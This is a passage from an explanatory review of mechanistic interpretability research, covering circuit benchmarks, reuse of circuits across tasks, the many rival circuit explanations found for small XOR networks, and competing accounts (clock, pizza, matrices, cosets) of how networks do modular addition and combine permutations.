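Researchers can at least make their results comparable by fixing these choices. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), supplies four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so anyone can test a new search method on the same material. The method gets two scores, both based on the circuit's faithfulness f at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the network's connections to all of them. The first score is the area under the curve of f, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and f = 1, which is lower for circuits that perform about as well as the network, neither better nor worse. Outperforming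 GPT-2, as one circuit did on sentences about Mary, would improve the first score and worsen the second.

The benchmark can show which methods find small circuits that reproduce a model's performance on these prompts. It also includes one model that the researchers trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, so they can check the connections a method finds in that model against the right answer. There is no such answer for ordinary models. The benchmark also can't show that a network treats "arithmetic" as one thing, because the benchmark supplies the category, the corrupted prompts and the correct answers. Each problem in its arithmetic set is worded in six ways, but a single score for the whole set wouldn't reveal whether the model uses one mechanism or six. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of corrupted prompt affects what the task is; if the prompt swaps in a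 random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the recipient over that name.

### The same parts in different tasks

Conversely, there is good evidence that one set of parts can serve several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) appear in both. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from earlier in the text. The circuits differ mainly in what happens between those steps. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the copying away from the wrong name, while in the colour task other heads steer it towards the right object.

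GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6 per cent of the colours task right, so Merullo and colleagues tried to supply what the names circuit has and the colours circuit lacks. They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This rise is weak evidence by itself because the intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong. The stronger evidence is that the copying heads, which they hadn't touched, then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

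An overlap of 78 per cent is notable only if most pairs of circuits overlap less. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for the dates of wars shares almost no heads with the indirect-object circuit. But high overlap can be normal in larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks. When the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, one standard search gives overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00 for every pair of tasks in the Gemma-2 models, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects are identical. For most circuit sizes, disabling another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. When the units are single neurons, the overlap is never above 0.19, except between two sets of science questions. The overlap between two tasks' circuits therefore depends heavily on the size of the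 units.

Different tasks can share individual features. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The feature is active in plain sums such as 36 + 59, but also when the model works out the year for a citation or fills in a spreadsheet.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire looked for features in GPT-2 small using a single prompt about a war that began in 1711. One feature it found also responds just before the largest number in lists of prices, percentages and measurements. Goodfire takes this feature to represent "greater than" in general. That label is doubtful because the feature's measured effect on the output is to promote large numbers, without clearly taking account of the year the war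 began.

The best-documented case is Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it does addition in the same place whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or ordinary sums. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February. It does this instead of moving six places round a circle, even though it represents the names of the months in one.

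The model represents each number by its positions on several dials, whose sizes include 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the August example, 6 + 8. The sum is at position 0 on the dial of size 2 and position 4 on the dials of sizes 5 and 10. Together with the positions on the larger dials, these identify the sum as 14. None of the dials has size 12, although there are 12 months.

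Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. When Feucht and colleagues disabled them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. Accuracy was still 86 per cent when they instead disabled every other neuron in that MLP.

They then moved the result of the addition from one task to another. Copying the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made it answer "February", and this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying the state from the August question into a sum made it answer 14. Copying in this direction gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month.

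Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they didn't test questions that count backwards. To steer the answer by adjusting the dials directly, they had to set the signals to ten times their natural strength, so other parts of the model probably carry some of the information. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also finds the same base-10 dials in the model and reports that further training sharpens them.

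A circuit can be more general still. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained small transformers on puzzles that define a new function in every prompt. A prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The network must then work out "A S B". The heads that Tang and colleagues identified do this in three steps:

1. They replace each colour in the example with the position of its symbol. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol, and blue to B, the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
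2. They attach the same positions to the new symbols, which makes A first and B third.
3. They read off the pattern with the new colours, which gives blue, red, blue.

The main network got 94 per cent of new puzzles right. Its circuit copies a pattern of positions from whatever example the prompt contains, without representing what S means, so the same heads work for every function in this family. Someone with a perfect description of the circuit, but not the prompt, could not say which function the network was computing.

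### Two readings of reuse

These results support two conclusions about tasks. One is that a circuit carries out a general operation, such as adding or copying, and the prompt or the rest of the network makes that operation part of a particular task. In Tang and colleagues' puzzles, the prompt supplies the function. In Llama, the parts before layer 18 turn "August" into 8, and the parts after it turn 14 into "February" or "14".

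The other conclusion is that the researchers' task labels don't match the divisions in the network's computation. We may count "months" and "sums" as two tasks when the model performs only one, addition. Subject–verb agreement may also be several tasks in GPT-2, even though we give it one name.

Wu and colleagues take the second view furthest, proposing to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Researchers could apply this definition by experiment, but it makes it true by definition that each task has one circuit. It also needs a rule for when two circuits count as the same, and the results on search settings show how much could depend on that rule. Wu and colleagues accept that there is not yet a principled way to tell which templates use the same circuit. A search that returns a single circuit doesn't settle whether prompts share a circuit either. *Data-driven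 Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* deliberately mixed two tasks and found that existing methods merged the two mechanisms into one circuit.

Better experiments could help decide between the two views in particular cases. If the labels are wrong, sorting prompts by circuit should predict new facts better than sorting them by label. For example, it should better predict which prompts fail together when someone disables part of the network, or which improve together after further training. If a circuit performs a general operation, copying a value from one task into another should produce an answer that fits the second task. Llama's addition mechanism passes this test in both directions, though not every time.

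Overlap between circuits can also have less interesting causes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks but notes that both require a yes or a no, so the shared heads might only handle the answer. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) examines whether changing only the task, with the facts in the prompt fixed, makes the same components respond to different facts and affect later components differently. That comparison would show whether a shared head does the same job in both tasks, which a count of shared heads can't show.

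For Llama, both conclusions are partly right. The model uses one addition mechanism for tasks that we label differently, but we can't replace the labels with that mechanism. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model often computes the sum correctly, 10 + 20 = 30, and still names the wrong month. The circuit's output is correct as addition, but the model's answer is wrong because the calendar repeats every twelve months, so month 30 is June.

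## How many circuits and algorithms can fit one small network?

When two searches of a language model return different circuits, the search may be noisy, or the model may contain several circuits that fit. Language models are too large to check every candidate, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network with six hidden neurons, they found more than 45,000 descriptions that met the standards they took from the field.

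They trained their networks on logic gates, which take in 0s and 1s and return a 0 or a 1. Their main example is XOR (exclusive or), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That makes 18 connections and 262,144 ways to choose which to keep, few enough for a computer to try them all. The possible algorithms are also easy to list, because each is a formula built from simpler gates. There are 56 such formulas for XOR with a depth of at most three.

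Méloux and colleagues borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. A method is identifiable if its tests leave only one valid explanation of a behaviour, rather than two or more incompatible ones. Two explanations are incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "where-then-what". To test a circuit, they deleted everything else and ran what remained as a separate network:

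circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree / all inputs tested).

They then interpreted each circuit that had zero error. For each neuron, they chose a cut-off, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a gate that would compute these values from those of the preceding neurons. They ignored interpretations that merely swapped 0 and 1.

Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then try to locate it in the network, a strategy called "what-then-where". Using this strategy, Méloux and colleagues took a formula for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They scored each mapping by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps of internal values after which the network and the formula give the same output. A mapping is perfect if it scores 1 for every intermediate value.

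### Two formulas for XOR, worked by hand

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a researcher's blog post about the study, gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. Its network has a single hidden layer of three neurons. The first copies input x₁, the second copies x₂, and the third is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when

h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ > ½.

In the post, a professor asks two students, Alice and Bob, how this network computes XOR. Alice finds two signals in the hidden layer. h₁ − h₃ means "x₁ but not x₂", and h₂ − h₃ means "x₂ but not x₁". She concludes that the output neuron is an OR gate, which returns 1 if either signal is 1. Bob finds two other signals. 1 − h₃ is a NAND gate, which returns 1 unless both inputs are 1, and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is an OR gate on the inputs. He concludes that the output neuron is an AND gate, which returns 1 only if both signals are 1.

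| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice's signals | OR of Alice's signals | Bob's signals | AND of Bob's signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Alice and Bob are both right about the arithmetic. Alice's signals add up to h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and an OR gate needs a total above ½. Bob's add up to 1 + h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and an AND gate needs a total above 1½, which is the same condition. Forcing the hidden neurons into states that no input produces doesn't separate the two accounts either. The three neurons have eight combinations of 0 and 1, and both accounts give the network's actual output for all eight, as long as we read a signal above 1 as 1 and a signal below 0 as 0.

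A reasonable extra rule can decide between the students, so *Paper Spotlight* goes too far when it concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. The interchange test assumes that different intermediate values sit in different neurons. Only Bob's account can meet this condition. We can read his OR from h₁ and h₂ and his NAND from h₃, but each of Alice's signals needs at least two neurons and there are only three. The same rule doesn't always single out one account, however, since both formulas passed when Méloux and colleagues tested them on their own trained network, which has more neurons.

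### The counts

In that network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The two formulas together had 159 perfect mappings, counting only minimal ones.

They then trained many more networks to see what affects these numbers.

| What they changed | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
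| Width of hidden layers, from 2 to 5 neurons | Median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Gates learned at once, from 1 to 6 | Interpretations fell up to 4 gates, with no significant change after that | Mappings followed the same pattern |
| Error at which training stopped, from 0.1 to 0.000001 | Fewer circuits and interpretations at 0.1, otherwise no change | Slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors |
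| Random noise added to the training inputs | Average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |

No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. The circuit-first numbers for these networks are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network's components. Longer training doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also found several descriptions in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so training isn't the cause.

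The counts fell when networks learned several gates, which is more encouraging. Méloux and colleagues had expected such networks to use their neurons more efficiently, perhaps relying on a smaller part of the network for each gate. The drop fits this explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference, examines which conditions produce equivalent circuits. Its small networks also learned logic tasks, and wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push many weights towards zero were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, which is disappointing because people often hope sparse networks will be easier to explain. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal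 pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits, so many circuits don't necessarily mean many pathways.

### Which descriptions really conflict?

Méloux and colleagues consider most of their 45,000 descriptions incompatible, but their worked examples suggest that many of the conflicts are slight. For a second XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations of one sparse circuit, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. The first two agree about all four hidden neurons and differ only about the output. In one, the output is 1 whenever the first neuron of the second layer is 0. The other also requires the second neuron in that layer to be 1. These rules disagree only when both neurons are 0, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs.

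If we count interpretations as the same when they agree on every neuron's value for all four inputs, the 24 reduce to six. The counts for larger circuits could shrink even further, because more gates mean more states that never occur. An experimenter could also decide between the two output rules by forcing both neurons to 0 and watching the output. But the circuit-first search, which produced all but 159 of the descriptions of the first network, required only that the gates fit the neurons' activity on ordinary test inputs.

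The remaining six interpretations differ in where they put the cut-offs. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. This neuron is a NAND gate with a low cut-off and a NOR gate, which returns 1 only when both inputs are 0, with a high one. If we allow the neuron three values instead of two, we can describe its activity as falling as the number of 1s rises, and both gates follow from that description. These readings conflict because the method requires every neuron to stand for a 0 or a 1.

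The algorithm-first search was much more selective. In the same network, 52 of the 56 formulas had no perfect mapping. The four that passed had 12 mappings in total, and all four amount to "at least one input is 1, but not both". Two of these formulas are the same procedure with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, and the other two repeat a step unnecessarily. On this network, the test nearly identified a single algorithm, but it didn't identify a single location for it, because either of two first-layer neurons could serve as the OR gate.

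In the first network, however, Alice's formula and Bob's formula both passed a test that intervenes on the network, and swapping 0s and 1s can't turn one into the other. This is because each of Alice's intermediate values singles out one of the two inputs on which XOR is 1, while each of Bob's singles out one of the two on which XOR is 0. This is good evidence that the usual criteria don't always determine the algorithm, even though the headline number greatly exaggerates how many different algorithms there are.

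### How much depends on running the circuit alone?

A circuit that gives the right answers by itself may have duplicates elsewhere in the network, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If a network computes XOR along two parallel paths, each path can give the right answers alone, and so can both together. These circuits conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the only mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may be related in this way, or be the same circuit with a few harmless connections added.

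A series of blog posts called "Which Circuit is it?" investigates whether stricter tests would leave fewer candidate circuits. *How far can observation take us* reports that, in an XOR network with only four hidden neurons, several circuits get all four inputs right. Many of these circuits don't contain one another, so extra connections can't account for all the variety. The series then tests the circuits on harder inputs, with random noise or with unusual values, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1. These tests still don't clearly separate the two best circuits, numbered 34 and 44. In another network, trained with almost no noise, circuit 44 handles noise better than circuit 47 but does worse on the unusual values.

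This makes sense because the four inputs largely don't constrain how the network behaves on other inputs. Training with noise partly constrains its behaviour on nearby inputs. Without noise, two circuits can agree perfectly on the task but behave very differently on nearby inputs, and it isn't obvious how much that should count against either circuit as an account of XOR.

Changing activations inside the network gives a clearer answer. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, circuit 34 follows the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 when the changes stay within the neurons' normal range. But extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits make every circuit fail to match the network. The post takes this as a sign that the boundary of a circuit leaks. This result is weak evidence about normal operation, since ordinary-sized changes to the same neurons had little effect.

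*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* finally separates the two circuits by activation patching, treating each whole circuit as one component. Several circuits get perfect scores when the patch replaces the circuit's own activations. Their scores differ when the patch replaces everything outside the circuit, which tests whether the rest of the network can restore the right answer and whether it can destroy it. Circuit 34 alone has the best score on both tests, which use just the four ordinary inputs.

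Running circuits as standalone networks therefore accounts for some of the ambiguity, at least in this network. But circuit 34 is a set of neurons, and one can keep different connections between them. Several versions tied for the best scores, and in some pairs neither version contained the other, so the better tests identified the neurons but not the connections.

### Would the sparsest circuit settle it?

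Choosing the smallest circuit to break a tie would at least remove connections that do nothing, but sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They doubt that this criterion is enough, and ask why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't always leave a single explanation, because circuits can tie for size. *How far can observation take us* shows two perfect circuits with the same number of connections in different arrangements. The two possible locations for the OR gate in the second XOR network also tie, since each uses one neuron. Sparsity also doesn't determine how to interpret the chosen circuit. The circuit with 24 interpretations was one of the 12 sparsest in its network, and if we chose it, we would still have to decide what its neurons compute.

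"Smallest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small XOR network in which four definitions of a minimal circuit give different results. Some of its components cancel in pairs. Removing both components of a pair that always cancels doesn't change the output, but removing only one may change it. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore keep a useless pair, while a search for the fewest components would drop it. The second search is a better guide to what the task requires, but it has to test combinations of components, which is rarely practical in a large network.

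Even a very small circuit may contain no essential parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a paper on language models, reports a circuit of three connections in which no single connection is indispensable. A short list of parts that can do a job is useful as a compact description, but it doesn't show that the model depends on those parts.

### From logic gates to larger networks

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 128 neurons, and ends with three layers of three neurons and a single output. Searching the whole network was impossible, so they split it at the first three-neuron layer. They ran the training images through the first part and used the results as inputs to the second part, where they could test every circuit and found 3,209 valid ones.

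Any valid circuit for the first part can be combined with any of these 3,209, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the first part has at least one. If the first part has none, neither does the full network. Keeping the whole first part as its circuit, if that is allowed, meets the condition because it reproduces its own results. But the resulting circuits then differ only among the last 21 of the network's roughly 117,000 connections. The experiment shows that the last part of a larger network can still be ambiguous, but it provides very little evidence about whether the network recognises the shape of a digit in several ways.

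It is hard to predict from these experiments how many descriptions would fit a language model. The number of descriptions rose with the width of the network but fell with the number of tasks it learned, and a language model has far more neurons and also learns a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result might not apply to larger models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

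Experiments on language models have since found both different circuits and signs of a common mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, such as "A B C D … A B C", where the right answer is "D". Searches found different circuits for common and rare tokens, and even for tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most token groups were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from runs on common and rare tokens were also interchangeable.

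These tests could have detected separate mechanisms if any were large enough. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components showed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the same tests detected the difference. So the many circuits for copying in Pythia are probably different selections from one redundant mechanism, at least at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks.

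*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches harder for alternatives by running the search several times and penalising each new circuit for overlapping with the others. On many standard tasks, this produced circuits that shared very little structure but were all sparse, faithful and complete by the usual tests. So a core that turns up in most ordinary searches may be the easiest set of connections to find, but not the only one that works. The paper's theoretical explanation is that several circuits with little in common should arise naturally when a model stores many features in overlapping directions.

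Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation when their goal is prediction or control. They could adopt stricter criteria, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out, or by combining several kinds of test. Or they might have to accept a limit like the one in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. The XOR experiments are a reason to try stricter criteria first, because intervening on the network ruled out most of the formulas and patching narrowed the candidate sets of neurons to one.

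## Have researchers read different algorithms off the same trained network?

Research teams have read different algorithms off networks trained the same way, and in one case off the same trained networks. The networks do modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, or combine permutations. They make good test cases because people know the right answer for every input and have studied the weights closely. Researchers proposed each of these algorithms separately and gathered evidence for it, whereas a computer enumerated the rival descriptions of the XOR networks.

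### Adding by rotation

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used 30 per cent of the possible pairs for training, and after about 10,000 passes through these, the network also added nearly all the other pairs correctly. They then worked out from its weights and activations how it did the addition.

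The network places each number on a circle, as a clock face does. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

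sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer c by how close it lies to the sum:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle of one step, here 30°. For 10 + 3, the score is 1 for 1 o'clock and 0.87 for 12 and 2, so the right answer wins only narrowly. A second circle widens the gap. If each step on it is 150°, neighbouring hours land far apart, and 12 and 2 now score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour. The network with 113 positions uses five circles.

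Nanda and colleagues found these circles throughout the network. The stored coordinates use six of the 56 possible step sizes, and the later parts of the network rely on five. Ten combinations of MLP activations, two for each circle, closely follow the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The scoring formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the logits, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the error on pairs outside the training set. Removing the five step sizes reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is much stronger evidence than finding a circuit that merely gives the right answers, because the formula predicts 113 separate scores for each of 12,769 pairs.

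To see the circles, though, researchers have to put the numbers in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that learn modular multiplication use only a few frequencies, and that their neurons fall into clear groups, when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of a suitable number. These networks had seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm, but the paper traces this appearance to the analysis. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If we arrange the numbers around a circle in this order, multiplication becomes rotation. The same rotation can therefore compute addition or multiplication, depending on which number is at each position.

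### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this rotation the clock algorithm and found that some networks add in another way, which they named the pizza algorithm. They compared two transformers that add on a dial with 59 positions: a standard one, and one whose attention they fixed so that it always gives both numbers the same weight. Both learned to add correctly, but the network with fixed attention uses the pizza algorithm.

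This algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points to get their midpoint. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Both pairs add up to 1 o'clock, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line forms two opposite slices, hence the name.

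Some midpoints are harder to read than others. With the centre at 0 and the rim at 1, the midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 0.97, but that of 10 and 3 is at only 0.26. If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre itself, so this method can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The pizza score therefore has an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

A dial with 59 positions has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble, and the network compensates by using several circles.

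The extra factor can be used to test which algorithm a network uses. The right answer's score should depend on the distance between a and b in the pizza network but not in the clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, for complete dependence, to 1. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They then cut each network down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero for particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. For each of the three main circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

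Another of their tests is less informative. If a network uses only the average of two points, moving a's point should change the scores the same way moving b's does. The effects were almost identical in the network with fixed attention and quite different in the standard one. But fixed attention makes the network add the two numbers' contributions before doing anything else, so the architecture nearly guarantees that the effects will match.

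Still, circuit analysis can distinguish two networks that give indistinguishable answers, and it can predict which sums will fail when someone damages a network. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between fixed and fully learned, and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the learned part grew. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using different circles for each. But only 34 per cent of the researchers' one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so clock and pizza don't cover every case. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left largely unexplained.

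The scores can also mislead researchers who don't look inside the network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain why supposed pizza networks often score more like clock networks. These networks also use circles with twice the step size, which help with the nearly opposite pairs and so hide the weakness that distinguishes pizza from clock.

Yip and colleagues also worked out how the pizza network doubles the angle, a step that earlier researchers had checked only by running every input. Each neuron responds to the midpoint's direction after a fixed shift φ, and its effect on the scores has a shift of almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

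∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The integral runs over a full circle of shifts, and each neuron contributes roughly one thin rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the distance factor. Two people could agree that a network uses the pizza algorithm without knowing any of this, so a correct account can still leave out how an important step works.

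### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare both to using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from its remainders. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can work out that the answer leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so it is 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

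A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that each group of neurons instead picks out numbers that lie close together on its circle, and that the answer is where these approximate sets overlap. They argue that networks need only a few circles, and that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the dial's size. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

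They compare their account to a general recipe for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, multiplying coordinates and averaging points are two implementations of the same algorithm. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong, because the two groups describe algorithms at different levels of detail. The general account predicts how many circles a network needs, and the more detailed one predicts that a damaged pizza network will fail on nearly opposite numbers.

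Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped the neurons in each by circle. In both networks, the inputs to one such group formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. The disc accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in those inputs. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found that neurons in both designs usually respond most strongly when a and b are close together, a supposed sign of the pizza circuit.

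Their results don't fully support the conclusion that the two are the same. In their table, they label the difference between the designs as very strong on the measure based on moving each input's point. They also report that some neurons in networks with learned attention respond partly to the sum of the angles, as the clock algorithm requires. If the clock network had only midpoints to work with, it is hard to see why its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the distance between a and b. The remaining 1 per cent of the variation may matter, since a small signal can still affect the answer. Removing it and checking whether the network then fails on nearly opposite pairs would help settle the matter.

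### Matrices or cosets?

Researchers disagree more directly about networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging things, such as cards, and combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order usually affects the result. The permutations of a set of cards form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where every combination can be undone. Hours on a clock also form a group, under addition.

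There are six ways to rearrange three cards. If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each rearrangement matches a rotation or reflection of the triangle, counting the rotation that moves nothing. We can write each of these as a matrix, a two-by-two grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation, and call it irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller representations.

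Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices. On their account, the network:

1. looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b;
2. multiplies them to get the matrix for the combination ab;
3. scores each candidate c by multiplying this result by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the numbers on the diagonal.

If c is correct, undoing it returns every card to its starting place, and for three cards the matrix's diagonal adds up to 2. If c is wrong, the diagonal adds up to 0 when a reflection remains and −1 when a rotation remains. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

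Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied a network that combines permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. Two representations explained about 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. One represents each permutation as a four-by-four matrix, and the other uses its sign, a single number that shows whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the network's input and output weights. Networks trained from different random starts often used different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method is shared but the particular circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

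Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion, that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. For example, sorting the six rearrangements of three cards by where they send card 1 gives three cosets of two rearrangements each. A network can use cosets without multiplying any matrices.

Suppose we do b and then a, and want to know whether card 1 ends up in place 3. Let x be the place where b puts card 1, and y the place whose card a moves to place 3. Card 1 ends up in place 3 exactly when x and y are the same. A neuron can check this by giving the three places the values 1, 0 and −1 and subtracting the value of x from the value of y. If the result isn't zero, card 1 ends up somewhere else. The neuron can't output negative numbers, so a second neuron subtracts the value of y from the value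 of x. Similar neurons check other cards and places, until only one rearrangement remains.

In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, the activity of more than 99 per cent of neurons depended at least partly on cosets, and most neurons fitted the pattern almost perfectly. The researchers found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the single number that gives the sign. They also tested a prediction that doesn't follow from the matrix account. If the neurons are checking whether a difference is zero, they should work better when they output its absolute value, and this change did reduce the error.

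The coset account also explains why the scores match the matrix formula. For three cards, the matrix's diagonal sums to one less than the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place. A correct c agrees with ab on all three cards and scores 2. A wrong c agrees on one card or none, and scores 0 or −1. A network that counts agreements could therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices.

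The accounts also differ on what counts as the same circuit. Stander and colleagues describe a coset circuit whose neurons match one of two representations, depending on the training run. These are two circuits under the matrix account but one under the coset account.

### How both descriptions can fit a neuron

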